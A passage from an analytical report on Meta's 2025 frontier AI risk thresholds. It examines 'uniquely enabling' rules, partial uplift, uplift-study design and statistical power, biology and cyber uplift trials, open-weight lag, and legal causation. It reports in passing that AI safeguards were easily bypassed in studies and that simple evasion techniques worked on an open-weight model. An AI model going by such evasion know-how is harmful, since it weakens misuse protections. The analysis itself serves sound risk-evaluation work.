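Meta did not spell out that defence, and there is little support for it elsewhere. The closest thing to support comes from the Frontier Model Forum, of which Meta is a member. Four days after Meta published its framework, the forum wrote that outcome-based thresholds like Meta's "may also serve as a promising compromise" between limits on estimated risk and limits on computing power. But the advantage it named was their focus on lasting threat scenarios, which suits capabilities with both good and bad uses. A developer could keep that focus and drop the uniqueness requirement, as Meta did in April 2026.

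## Whether partial help escapes the rule

An AI model may help an attacker with one part of a plan and be useless for the rest. The Center for AI Policy thought such a model would escape Meta's 2025 rules, because a model had to have every enabling capability to meet a threshold. That is nearly always right for the critical tier, which stopped development, but it is not right for the high tier, which barred release. The result for the high tier depended on what Meta chose to measure and how large an effect it considered significant.

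### The screen for enabling capabilities

Meta called its first round of testing an "absence validation test". Evaluators tested a model further only if it showed all the enabling capabilities for a scenario. Meta said it would typically repeat its evaluations near the end of training, so a capability missing at first could still count later.

If an essential capability is missing, the scenario can't happen and an expensive second test is pointless. But a capability this model lacks may still be supplied by a person or another program. In the scenario involving small, unskilled cells, for example, a model that has all the necessary expertise but explains it poorly would fail the screen, yet a novice could paste its answers into a second model and ask for a simpler version.

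Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that, for this reason, testing models one at a time can understate the danger. Meta did promise to account for tools that an attacker might add to its model. Those tools could include a second model, but Meta did not say how its screen would apply to such a combination.

The screen did not formally control entry to the high tier. Meta could study a model more closely on other grounds, and its table described significant uplift as a large improvement on "key capabilities or tasks" needed for a catastrophe, so a model with a single dangerous capability could qualify. However, Meta wrote only that closer study "may include" an uplift study, so a partly capable model might never get one.

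### A plan with four steps

Suppose a plan has four steps, and an attacker who reaches each one gets through it with a chance of 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.03

A new model raises the chance at the first step to 0.9 and does nothing for the others:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.09

With the model, an average of 9 in 100 attempts succeed, up from 3 without it. The model has therefore tripled the risk, even though attackers sometimes succeeded without it and it doesn't help them with three of the four steps.

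Even perfect help with the first step would raise the overall chance of success only to 10%, because the attacker must still complete the other steps. In general, if an attacker's original chance at a step is *q*, help with that step alone can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/*q*. Perfect help therefore doubles the overall chance if people already manage the step half the time, and multiplies it by 100 if only 1 person in 100 manages it.

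The model's tier depends on how one reads Meta's rules.

| Reading | How it applies to this model | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| A model is critical if the scenario would not occur without it | The plan already works 3% of the time | Not critical |
| A model is critical if it enables the scenario, whether or not others can | It lacks the capabilities for three steps, so it fails the screen | Not critical |
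| A model is critical if particular attacks would fail without it | It accounts for 6 of every 9 successes | Critical, if it could get past the screen |
| A model is high if it gives significant uplift on a key task | The chance at the first step rises by 60 points | High |
| A model is high if it adds many percentage points to the whole plan's chance | The chance rises by 6 points | Possibly moderate |
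| A model is high if it multiplies the whole plan's chance | The chance triples | Probably high |

Counting particular attacks is a strained reading, since Meta used "threat scenario" to mean a type of attack. The wording of the tier table favours looking at key tasks, which would keep this model in-house. But Meta did not rule out judging the plan as a whole, and a manager who judged it that way could say the same model adds 6 points.

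Partial help can make a model critical if it makes possible a step that nobody could complete before. If the first step's original chance were zero instead of 0.3, the plan would never work without the model and would work 9% of the time with it, so the model would uniquely enable the plan. The model would also pass the screen if Meta listed only the capabilities needed for that step and assumed that attackers would supply the others themselves. Meta could also write a scenario about that step alone.

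In both versions of the example, an attacker with the model succeeds 9 times in 100. Under the uniqueness test, Meta might have to stop development in the first version, where the model adds 9 percentage points of risk, but not in the second, where it still adds 6.

### How much uplift is significant

Meta could reply that the critical tier is not the relevant one, because it would not have released a model that provided significant uplift, even if the model helped with only one step. That answers the objection for open weights if Meta would have judged the uplift significant. Meta set no numerical threshold for significant uplift and left the final assessment to senior decision-makers.

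Other companies were no more precise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that the thresholds of all six member companies it compares, including Meta, rely on words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". Developers therefore have to use their own judgement, which makes their decisions hard to compare. The forum suggested that the industry try to agree on what these words mean.

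In February 2025, the month Meta published its framework, Raman and colleagues proposed treating a model as an intolerable risk if it raised an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points at any stage of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. If evaluators compare novices with experts instead, the threshold is halfway between the novices' level and the experts', provided the rise is at least 10 points. The model in the four-step example far exceeds the 25-point threshold because it adds 60 points at the first step.

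A line for individual stages can miss help that is spread out, however. Suppose a different model multiplies the chance at every step by 1.4. The four chances become 0.42, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.56, and none has risen by more than 20 points. But the whole plan now succeeds more often than it did with the model that transformed the first step:

0.42 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.56 ≈ 0.115

To catch both models, a developer would have to consider each step and also the plan as a whole.

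### How an uplift study works

Researchers usually recruit people who resemble the attackers in a scenario and divide them into two groups at random, so that neither group starts with more skill or enthusiasm. Both groups attempt the same task, but only one has the AI model. In most published studies, the other group has the internet but not the existing AI models that Meta listed in 2025. Ideally, the people judging the results don't know who had the model, and the researchers announce their main measure of success in advance so that they can't pick a more favorable one later.

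The difference between the groups estimates the uplift, but some of that difference may be luck. Researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large, usually less than 5% of the time. Meta meant something else by "significant uplift". Statistical significance depends partly on the size of the study, so a large study can detect a trivial effect while a small one misses a dangerous effect.

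The chance that a study will detect a real effect of a given size is its statistical power. It depends heavily on the number of participants and on how often people succeed. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 3% to 9% in the four-step plan, researchers would need roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.09 × 0.91) / 0.06² ≈ 240

people in each group, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. To detect the rise from 30% to 90% at the first step, about a dozen in each group would do. Testing the whole plan is more realistic, but a study of ordinary size could easily find nothing even though the model had tripled the risk.

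Researchers also can't ask people to carry out an attack, so they test them on a substitute task, such as writing a plan, answering questions or doing harmless laboratory work. They then have to judge how well success at that task predicts the ability to carry out a real attack.

### Meta's studies of Llama 3

Meta had run studies of this kind before it wrote the framework. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its paper on a family of open-weight models, describes a study on planning a chemical or biological attack. Teams of two, with either little or moderate relevant skill, had six hours to write a fictitious plan. Control teams had the internet, while the others also had Llama 3, with web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of scientific papers.

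Experts scored the plans at four stages for qualities such as scientific accuracy and likelihood of success, then pooled the scores. Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either model size, or in either the chemical or the biological scenarios. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

Meta wrote that it used a preliminary study to make sure it had enough participants. But its account omits the number of teams and the size of any difference, so outsiders can't tell how large an effect the study could have missed. Pooling the four stages into one score also makes partial help harder to see. If the stages counted equally, a 60-point gain at one stage would add only 15 points to the final score.

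A second study, on hacking, involved 62 volunteers from Meta, half experts and half novices. There was no separate control group, so everyone first attempted a simulated attack with the internet alone, then a different one of similar difficulty with the largest Llama 3 model. Meta again found no significant uplift. Practice on the first exercise should have made the model look more helpful than it was, but a slightly harder second exercise could have hidden a real benefit. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's fuller report on cybersecurity testing, reaches the same conclusion but still recommends that cloud companies hosting Llama 3 add a safety filter.

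Meta also tested whether two Llama 3 models could carry out a ransomware attack alone. In 20 runs with one and 23 with the other, the models mapped the target network efficiently and were moderately good at spotting weaknesses, but they never broke in. A model like this fails a screen that requires every capability, and it can't complete the attack alone. It could still save time for a human who knows how to do the rest, so the study with volunteers was also necessary.

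These results were typical of the time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the early research, reports that no study with an internet control group had found a significant increase in biological risk. A small 2023 study had suggested that AI might help, but it did not compare the AI models with the internet.

### The largest laboratory trial

Planning is only part of the work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully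 equipped laboratory and safety training but no instruction in the techniques.

The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned them to groups. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so, which showed no sign of uplift. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though mostly by margins that chance could explain. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the control group. This difference was statistically significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also finished that task about six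 days sooner.

The main result is imprecise because so few people completed the core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The trial therefore counts against a tripling like the one in the four-step example, at least for those models and users, but not against a doubling.

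Hong and colleagues planned their trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. After seeing the real figures, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers combined all five tasks in a single statistical model, which estimated that AI improved performance on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the procedures' 22 intermediate steps. The researchers devised the combined analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had planned to report.

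The trial provides no evidence that the help multiplied from step to step. A 1.4-fold improvement at each of four steps would almost quadruple the chance of completing all of them, as in the example above, but in the same statistical model, the estimated improvement on the three core tasks together was only 1.3-fold.

The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to join the tasks into one continuous process. A large effect in such a trial would not mean an equally large rise in attacks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

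A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), reported that the result surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk. That seems reasonable, since many had expected a large effect. The same author warned that the trial might understate what AI can do in the real world, because it measured the participants' skill with AI as well as the models. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Hong and colleagues cautioned against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

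### Larger effects on a computer

AI made much more difference when the work was done on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, typically did one task each, either with AI or without it.

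With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to more than 17%, and their odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), so luck is a very unlikely explanation. The novices did better with AI on seven of the eight sets of tests. On the eighth, the researchers had given everybody the key scientific paper, which may have removed much of AI's advantage. Four of the sets also had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

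The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models. Safeguards did not hold the novices back much either, since 89.6% of those using AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. But answering hard questions correctly is still far from doing competent laboratory work.

Both research teams mainly used models from the first half of 2025, including several of the same ones. If a Meta model had produced both sets of results, its tier would have depended on which study its managers trusted. The computer tests point to the high tier, because the model greatly improves performance on capabilities that Meta listed, such as specialist knowledge of biology. The laboratory trial points to the moderate tier, especially for the scenario in which small groups of people carry out complex laboratory procedures. The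 framework has no rule for resolving such a conflict.

Anthropic has acted on evidence of partial help, without requiring that the model make an attack possible from start to finish. Zhang and colleagues note that the company found notable uplift in its own trials on acquiring biological weapons, and that this contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025.

The laboratory result may also be weaker evidence that hands-on work is difficult than it first appeared. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined participants' AI conversations and notebooks from the Hong trial, looking at a task that began with choosing components, which people could do entirely on a computer, and continued with laboratory work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as requesting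 the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the laboratory work.

According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 participants used the wrong components in their last attempt, and another 4 used the right ones with the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. If better advice had led all 60 to the right components and method, and they had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably optimistic, since people who chose badly may also have been clumsier in the laboratory. But it shows how correcting one step done on a computer could roughly double the number who succeed without improving anyone's manual skill.

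Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written questions. The researchers expect trials of newer models to find more uplift. Only a new trial could confirm this, because better advice may not lead to better laboratory work. Still, the 2025 null result is weak evidence about a model released now.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. If so, a developer should be slow to assume that inexperience will stop an attacker at the steps its model can't help with.

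### Using a null result to justify a release

A null result is more useful when a developer has decided beforehand how large an effect would matter. Raman and colleagues describe two ways to apply this threshold. A developer can check whether its best estimate of uplift is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the confidence interval is. They recommend a larger study if the interval includes the threshold.

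The two methods can give different answers. In the Hong trial, AI raised success at growing cells by 13.5 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of −2 to 29. If that task counted as a stage of an attack, the best estimate would be under the 25-point line, but the upper end would be over it and the developer would have to do more testing. For the three core tasks together, the upper end is only about 6 points. Meta did not specify in its framework which of these figures its managers should use, or how confident they had to be before placing a model in the moderate tier.

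More testing takes time. According to METR's account, the Hong trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to prepare. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The author therefore suggested running large trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests between them. A company could release a model based on the quick tests and tighten its safeguards if the next trial showed a problem.

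As the author acknowledged, that plan works only if the company can meaningfully reverse its decision. A developer that intends to publish weights has to finish the trial first. It also has to allow for the model becoming more helpful after release, because people may take months to learn to use it well or to build tools for it.

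## Whether comparable models elsewhere keep the rule from applying

A model can give attackers everything a threat scenario requires and still stay out of Meta's critical tier if another model would serve them equally well. The outcome depends mostly on which model came first and whether attackers can use the other one in practice.

### Two equal models

Suppose an attack succeeds 3% of the time without AI and 9% of the time with model A. Model B, from another developer, also raises the rate to 9%, and having both models raises it no further.

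| Models attackers can use | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3% |
| A only | 9% |
| B only | 9% |
| Both | 9% |

Once attackers can get both models, removing either one leaves the chance of a successful attack at 9%, because they switch to the other. Removing both would lower it to 3%, so together the models account for two in every three successful attacks. Meta's test removes only one model at a time, so under that test neither model accounts for any successful attacks.

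The attack works 3% of the time without AI, so model A would fail the literal test even if model B did not exist. If that rate were 0%, A would qualify as the only model that enables the attack, but only until attackers got B.

The more equally capable models there are, the less a model's tier under the rule reflects the danger. If there were ten, removing nine would prevent no attacks, because attackers could use the tenth. A dangerous ability can put a model in the critical tier while that model alone has it, but once the ability is common, no model qualifies.

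### First and later releases

If the 0% figure still holds, and A is ready in January and B in June, nothing else enables the attack in January. A developer that followed Meta's rule would have to stop work on A unless it found a mitigation or a further barrier. But if A's developer has no such rule and publishes the weights, B will never uniquely enable the attack, even though it is equally dangerous. The rule can therefore stop the first model at a given level of danger but not later models at the same level.

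One reason to treat the two differently is that publishing A changes what attackers can do, while publishing B may not. But B's developer is then free to publish only because of a competitor's decision, which may have been careless.

In practice, a freeze might also last only until another developer releases a comparable model. If A's developer freezes it in January and someone else publishes B in June, the attack would then occur without A. Under Meta's table of tiers, only adequate mitigations end a freeze, but Meta could also drop an outcome that was no longer "net new" and re-evaluate its models under the revised framework.

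Unreleased models raise a further problem. Suppose two companies finish equally capable models in the same month and keep them on their own servers. If neither knows about the other, each judges its own model unique and stops, and attackers get nothing. If they learn of each other and count the rival model as an alternative, neither model is unique and both companies may continue. That would be perverse, because attackers can't use either model yet. A sensible reading would ignore a rival model until someone releases or steals it, but Meta did not include that condition.

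*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that it is unclear whether a company's own models belong in the comparison. If they do, a company can cite a model it has already published, as it can cite a competitor's, to argue that the rule doesn't apply to a new one it wants to publish.

### Whether a guarded closed model counts

Now suppose that A is a closed model whose developer blocks dangerous requests, while B has the same abilities and open weights. Write *s* for the share of attackers who get past A's safeguards. Those attackers succeed 9% of the time and the rest succeed 3% of the time, so the average before B's release is 3 + 6*s* percent. Afterwards, everyone can use B and the average is 9%. Publishing B therefore adds

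9 − (3 + 6*s*) = 6(1 − *s*) percentage points

B adds nothing if everyone can get past A's safeguards, 3 points if half can, and the full 6 if nobody can, which is what it would add if A did not exist.

The literal test for uniqueness is much less sensitive to safeguards. If the 3% is set back to zero and 1 attacker in 100 gets past the safeguards, the attack works 0.09% of the time before B's release and 9% of the time after it. B makes success a hundred times as likely, but it isn't unique, because the attack occasionally worked without it. Meta's managers could reasonably have ignored such a small failure rate, but the definition didn't require them to.

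The value of *s* varies with the model and the task. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple ways of evading safeguards in simulated tests. These worked 64% to 100% of the time on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, but failed against guarded Claude models from Anthropic. They judged that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the hacking capabilities available to malicious actors, even though Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown similar strengths five months earlier. They treated a guarded model as a poor substitute for an open one.

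Their employer, Anthropic, sells closed models and competes with Z.AI. A determined attacker would also try more than simple techniques. Contrary evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' biology study, where safeguards did little to hold back the novices, so *s* was close to 1 for those people and tasks.

Tse and colleagues recommend comparing an open-weight model with both existing tools and proprietary models. They say the open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. But they also say an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can control how they use it. The two recommendations are compatible if "accessible" excludes help that a closed model reliably refuses to give.

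That reading is harder to reconcile with their advice on how much scrutiny a release needs. They reserve the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed models, and recommend standardised evaluations for those that match them. But an open-weight model that only matches the best closed model may be the first at its level that anyone can use without restrictions.

Meta's definition depends on whether a scenario "would not occur", which favours counting a closed model only to the extent that attackers can use it. On that reading, the first open-weight model to reach a given level of capability could be unique even if closed models had been equally capable for months. If closed models count in full despite their safeguards, an open-weight model would have to surpass every other model in some dangerous skill.

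### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones by a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag using an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, he measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open model's weights were released.

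The leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its score of 337 matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model that came out 64 days before Kimi's weights did. Counting to 3 December instead gives 93 days, because that includes the 29 days after Kimi's release. The 64-day lag is more relevant to uniqueness because it measures how long a closed model had been at that level before an open-weight one caught up. At release, Meta's own Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, and DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model, was 130 days behind.

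Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. It scored 323, below Kimi, whose weights had been public for nearly four weeks. If the index were a fair guide to a threat scenario, Ergo could not uniquely enable that scenario, whether or not closed models counted. Closed models matched Kimi but no other open-weight model did, so whether Kimi could uniquely enable the scenario would depend on how well the closed models' safeguards worked.

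Estimates of the lag in hacking are mostly longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from several cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests. They also counted back from October rather than from GLM-5.3's release, so their estimate overstates the lag on release day.

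AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compares release dates instead. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's 8 December update, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that the gap had broadly held. Kimi performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one.

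| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day its weights came out | 64 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, leading open-weight models in July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Hacking, GLM-5.3 in October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These averages can hide large differences between skills. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, but in hacking it was similar to one from February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in hacking than in general, the reverse of the pattern in Epoch AI's figures. A model that trails on an index could still be the first to enable a particular scenario.

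The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results may be a better guide to new tasks. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make their real lead longer. None of the gaps in the table is specific to chemical or biological weapons, which account for half of Meta's six outcomes.

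A model's lead can also last longer when attackers have limited hardware. *Epoch AI's Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips catch up with the frontier within a year. A small model could therefore be the first model at its capability level that many attackers can run, months after larger open-weight models reached that level.

Even a short lead can matter. Suppose a developer publishes a model five months before anyone else would have published its equal, attackers make 10 attempts a month, and the model raises their chance of success by 6 percentage points. The expected number of extra successes is

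10 × 0.06 × 5 = 3

Someone else's later release would not undo those attacks. Defenders can also use the time before an open-weight model catches up. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

### The same comparison in the release decision

Meta needed to find only significant uplift to withhold a model. But a rival model can eliminate uplift as easily as uniqueness, because Meta measured uplift against a control group that could use existing AI models.

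In the earlier example, an attack works 3% of the time without AI. If researchers test B before A exists, the control group succeeds 3% of the time and the group with B succeeds 9%. Meta might call that 6-point uplift significant. After A's release, both groups succeed 9% of the time, so the uplift is zero. B then belongs in the moderate tier and Meta may publish it, which would be true even if the framework didn't include the word "uniquely".

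A result of zero is correct if A is a true substitute for B, but not if the study makes A more available than it really is. When B will have open weights and A is closed, the control group should use A with its normal safeguards, and the other group should use B with its safeguards removed. Giving the control group A without its safeguards would hide much of the risk of an open release.

Researchers can also miss a risk by giving each group only one model. Suppose A is good at planning an attack and B is good at fixing mistakes, so that either one alone gives a 9% chance of success but the two together give 20%. A study that gives A to one group and B to the other would find no difference. B's release would still raise the chance by 11 points for anyone who already had A, almost twice as much as A added when it came out. To detect that increase, researchers have to give the test group both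 models. Meta described a control group that "only" has existing resources, which implies that the test group has them too, but Meta did not say so explicitly.

A stronger control group also makes small effects harder to detect. Suppose B is slightly better than A and raises the chance from 9% to 12%. With the same power and significance level as in the earlier four-step example, researchers would need roughly

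(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 × 0.91 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.03² ≈ 1,600

people in each group, compared with about 240 to detect the rise from 3% to 9%. An ordinary study would probably find no significant difference, which is weak evidence that the models are equal.

### Two sufficient causes in law

Courts have dealt with a similar problem for more than a century, usually starting with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Meta's definition of uniqueness has the same structure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes applying the test to AI by asking, "but for the model, would the harm have occurred?"

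The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. For example, two people light separate fires, which merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so removing one would not have saved the house. The test therefore implies that neither person caused the loss, although nobody else was involved.

In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire from a locomotive may have merged with fires from other sources before destroying the plaintiff's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the railway. It approved an instruction that let the jury find the company liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage, even if another fire contributed.

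American courts came to call this the substantial-factor test. It avoids the absurd result with the two fires, but it gives a jury little guidance on what counts as substantial. Applied to AI, it would let a company treat B as a cause of an attack carried out with B, even though A would have worked just as well. The company would still have to decide how much help was enough.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more exact test in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. One of the fires, together with the dry timber and the wind, is enough to burn down the house without the other fire. The timber and the wind alone would not be enough, so that fire is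 a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other fire.

For AI, the set might consist of model B and the attacker's skill, materials and laboratory. If the attacker used B and the set was sufficient, B was a cause even if A was also available. B was not a cause if the attacker used only A, however capable B was.

Wright's test applies to events that have already happened, but a developer has to decide before anyone has used its model. An adapted version could compare what attackers could do if the new model were their only AI with what they could do without any AI. With the 0% baseline, A and B would both meet that test, whichever came first. So would a tenth equally capable model, though publishing it might add no danger. With the 3% baseline, the adapted test would also need a rule for models that only raise the odds, since Wright's test is about sufficient conditions.

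Which test is better depends on the purpose. To judge whether withholding B will prevent any attacks, B's developer needs the but-for comparison, with a realistic view of who can use A. But if a court uses that comparison to decide whether the developer shares responsibility for an attack carried out with B, it can end up excusing everyone involved.

### "Someone else will do it"

Philosophers have debated the same excuse as a question of individual ethics. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover accepted that the excuse has some force for people who judge acts by their consequences, but argued that they often overlook side effects, such as how one person's conduct influences what others do. Even if B's developer is right that attackers already have A, releasing B may still make a difference if a third company is waiting to see what its competitors do.

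Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined two people shooting a third at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed the victim, so neither shooter makes a difference to whether the victim dies. Parfit argued that each still acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together cause harm. To decide who belongs to the set, he looked for the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the two-model example, that group is the developers of A and B, and it excludes a company with a useless third model.

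Parfit's argument fits best when both developers are still deciding whether to publish. Each may expect the other to publish and conclude that its own restraint would be pointless. If both reason this way, attackers gain 6 percentage points that the two companies could have denied them by both holding back. Once A's weights are public, B's developer can no longer prevent that whole gain. It can still refuse to supply its own model for an attack, but refusing will prevent harm only if some attackers would find A harder to get or use than B.

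## Which baseline a rule should use

Model B adds 6 percentage points of risk compared with a world without AI, and none compared with a world that already has model A. Any rule that depends on such a comparison therefore needs a baseline. Alaga and Chen (2025) reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found them inconsistent about specifying one. Their paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separates a "pre-AI" baseline, which leaves out modern AI systems, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

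Both figures for model B are correct. The 6 points measure how much more dangerous the world is with models like B in it, and the zero measures how much difference releasing B now makes.

### What developers compare their models with

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a pre-AI baseline for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to tools "without access to frontier AI". OpenAI gives 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, as an example of the baseline date. Meta had left open whether "existing tools" included AI. OpenAI also adopted a "net new" criterion for the harms it tracks, and credited Meta's framework as one influence on its criteria.

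Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a similar baseline. Its misuse thresholds concern the harm a model adds "relative to a baseline without generative AI", according to a footnote.

Other companies have included existing models in the baseline. According to GovAI, Microsoft's 2025 framework measured what a model adds to current tools, including open-weight models. Amazon's framework referred to "existing tools, such as internet search", which may or may not include AI. GovAI also describes comparisons with human performance and with a developer's own previous model.

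| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, or the tools of a fixed past year | Everything AI has added since | OpenAI on biology; Google DeepMind on misuse |
| Everything available now, including AI | What one more release adds | Meta's 2025 uplift studies; Microsoft |
| A competitor's model | Whether this model is more dangerous than that one | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, when choosing safeguards |
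| The developer's previous model | The change from one version to the next | AISI's test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Human performance | How the model compares with people at a task | Tests that set models against experts |

Researchers can estimate a pre-AI baseline even when they can't run an experiment. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to break a threat scenario into parts and estimate each one as it would be without language models, using historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review, and then again with language models included. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to scenarios such as a ransomware attack on a small company. It compares a world in which AI gives attackers no significant benefit with one in which every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it.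 This measures the contribution of all AI together, so the result doesn't depend on which model came out first.

The method works less well when the AI system itself is the threat. If the danger is that people lose control of a model, the risk without AI is zero by definition, and there is no history to draw on.

### How small increases add up

Write *R*₀ for the risk before any AI model and *R*ₖ for the risk after the *k*-th release. A rule can limit the increase to *T* percentage points in two ways:

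marginal rule: *R*ₖ − *R*ₖ₋₁ ≤ *T*

fixed-baseline rule: *R*ₖ − *R*₀ ≤ *T*

Suppose *T* is 5 points, an attack succeeds 3% of the time without AI, and each of five releases adds 4 points.

| Release | Chance of success afterwards | Added by this release | Added since *R*₀ | Marginal rule | Fixed-baseline rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 4 | 4 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 | 11% | 4 | 8 | Allowed | Blocked |
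| 3 | 15% | 4 | 12 | Allowed | Blocked |
| 4 | 19% | 4 | 16 | Allowed | Blocked |
| 5 | 23% | 4 | 20 | Allowed | Blocked |

The last four rows show what happens if developers go ahead regardless of the fixed-baseline rule. Under the marginal rule, nobody has broken any limit, yet the attack has become more than seven times as likely to succeed. In general, the total increase after *n* releases is the sum of the separate ones:

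*R*ₙ − *R*₀ = (*R*₁ − *R*₀) + (*R*₂ − *R*₁) + … + (*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁) ≤ *nT*

The marginal rule therefore allows at most *nT*, a limit that grows with every release until it reaches 100%, the highest possible probability.

The example assumes that the increases are real and that each one comes on top of the last. If five studies had each compared using a model with using no AI and found a 4-point effect, the models might be substitutes for one another, in which case the total would be 4 points instead of 20. The example also assumes that defences don't improve between releases.

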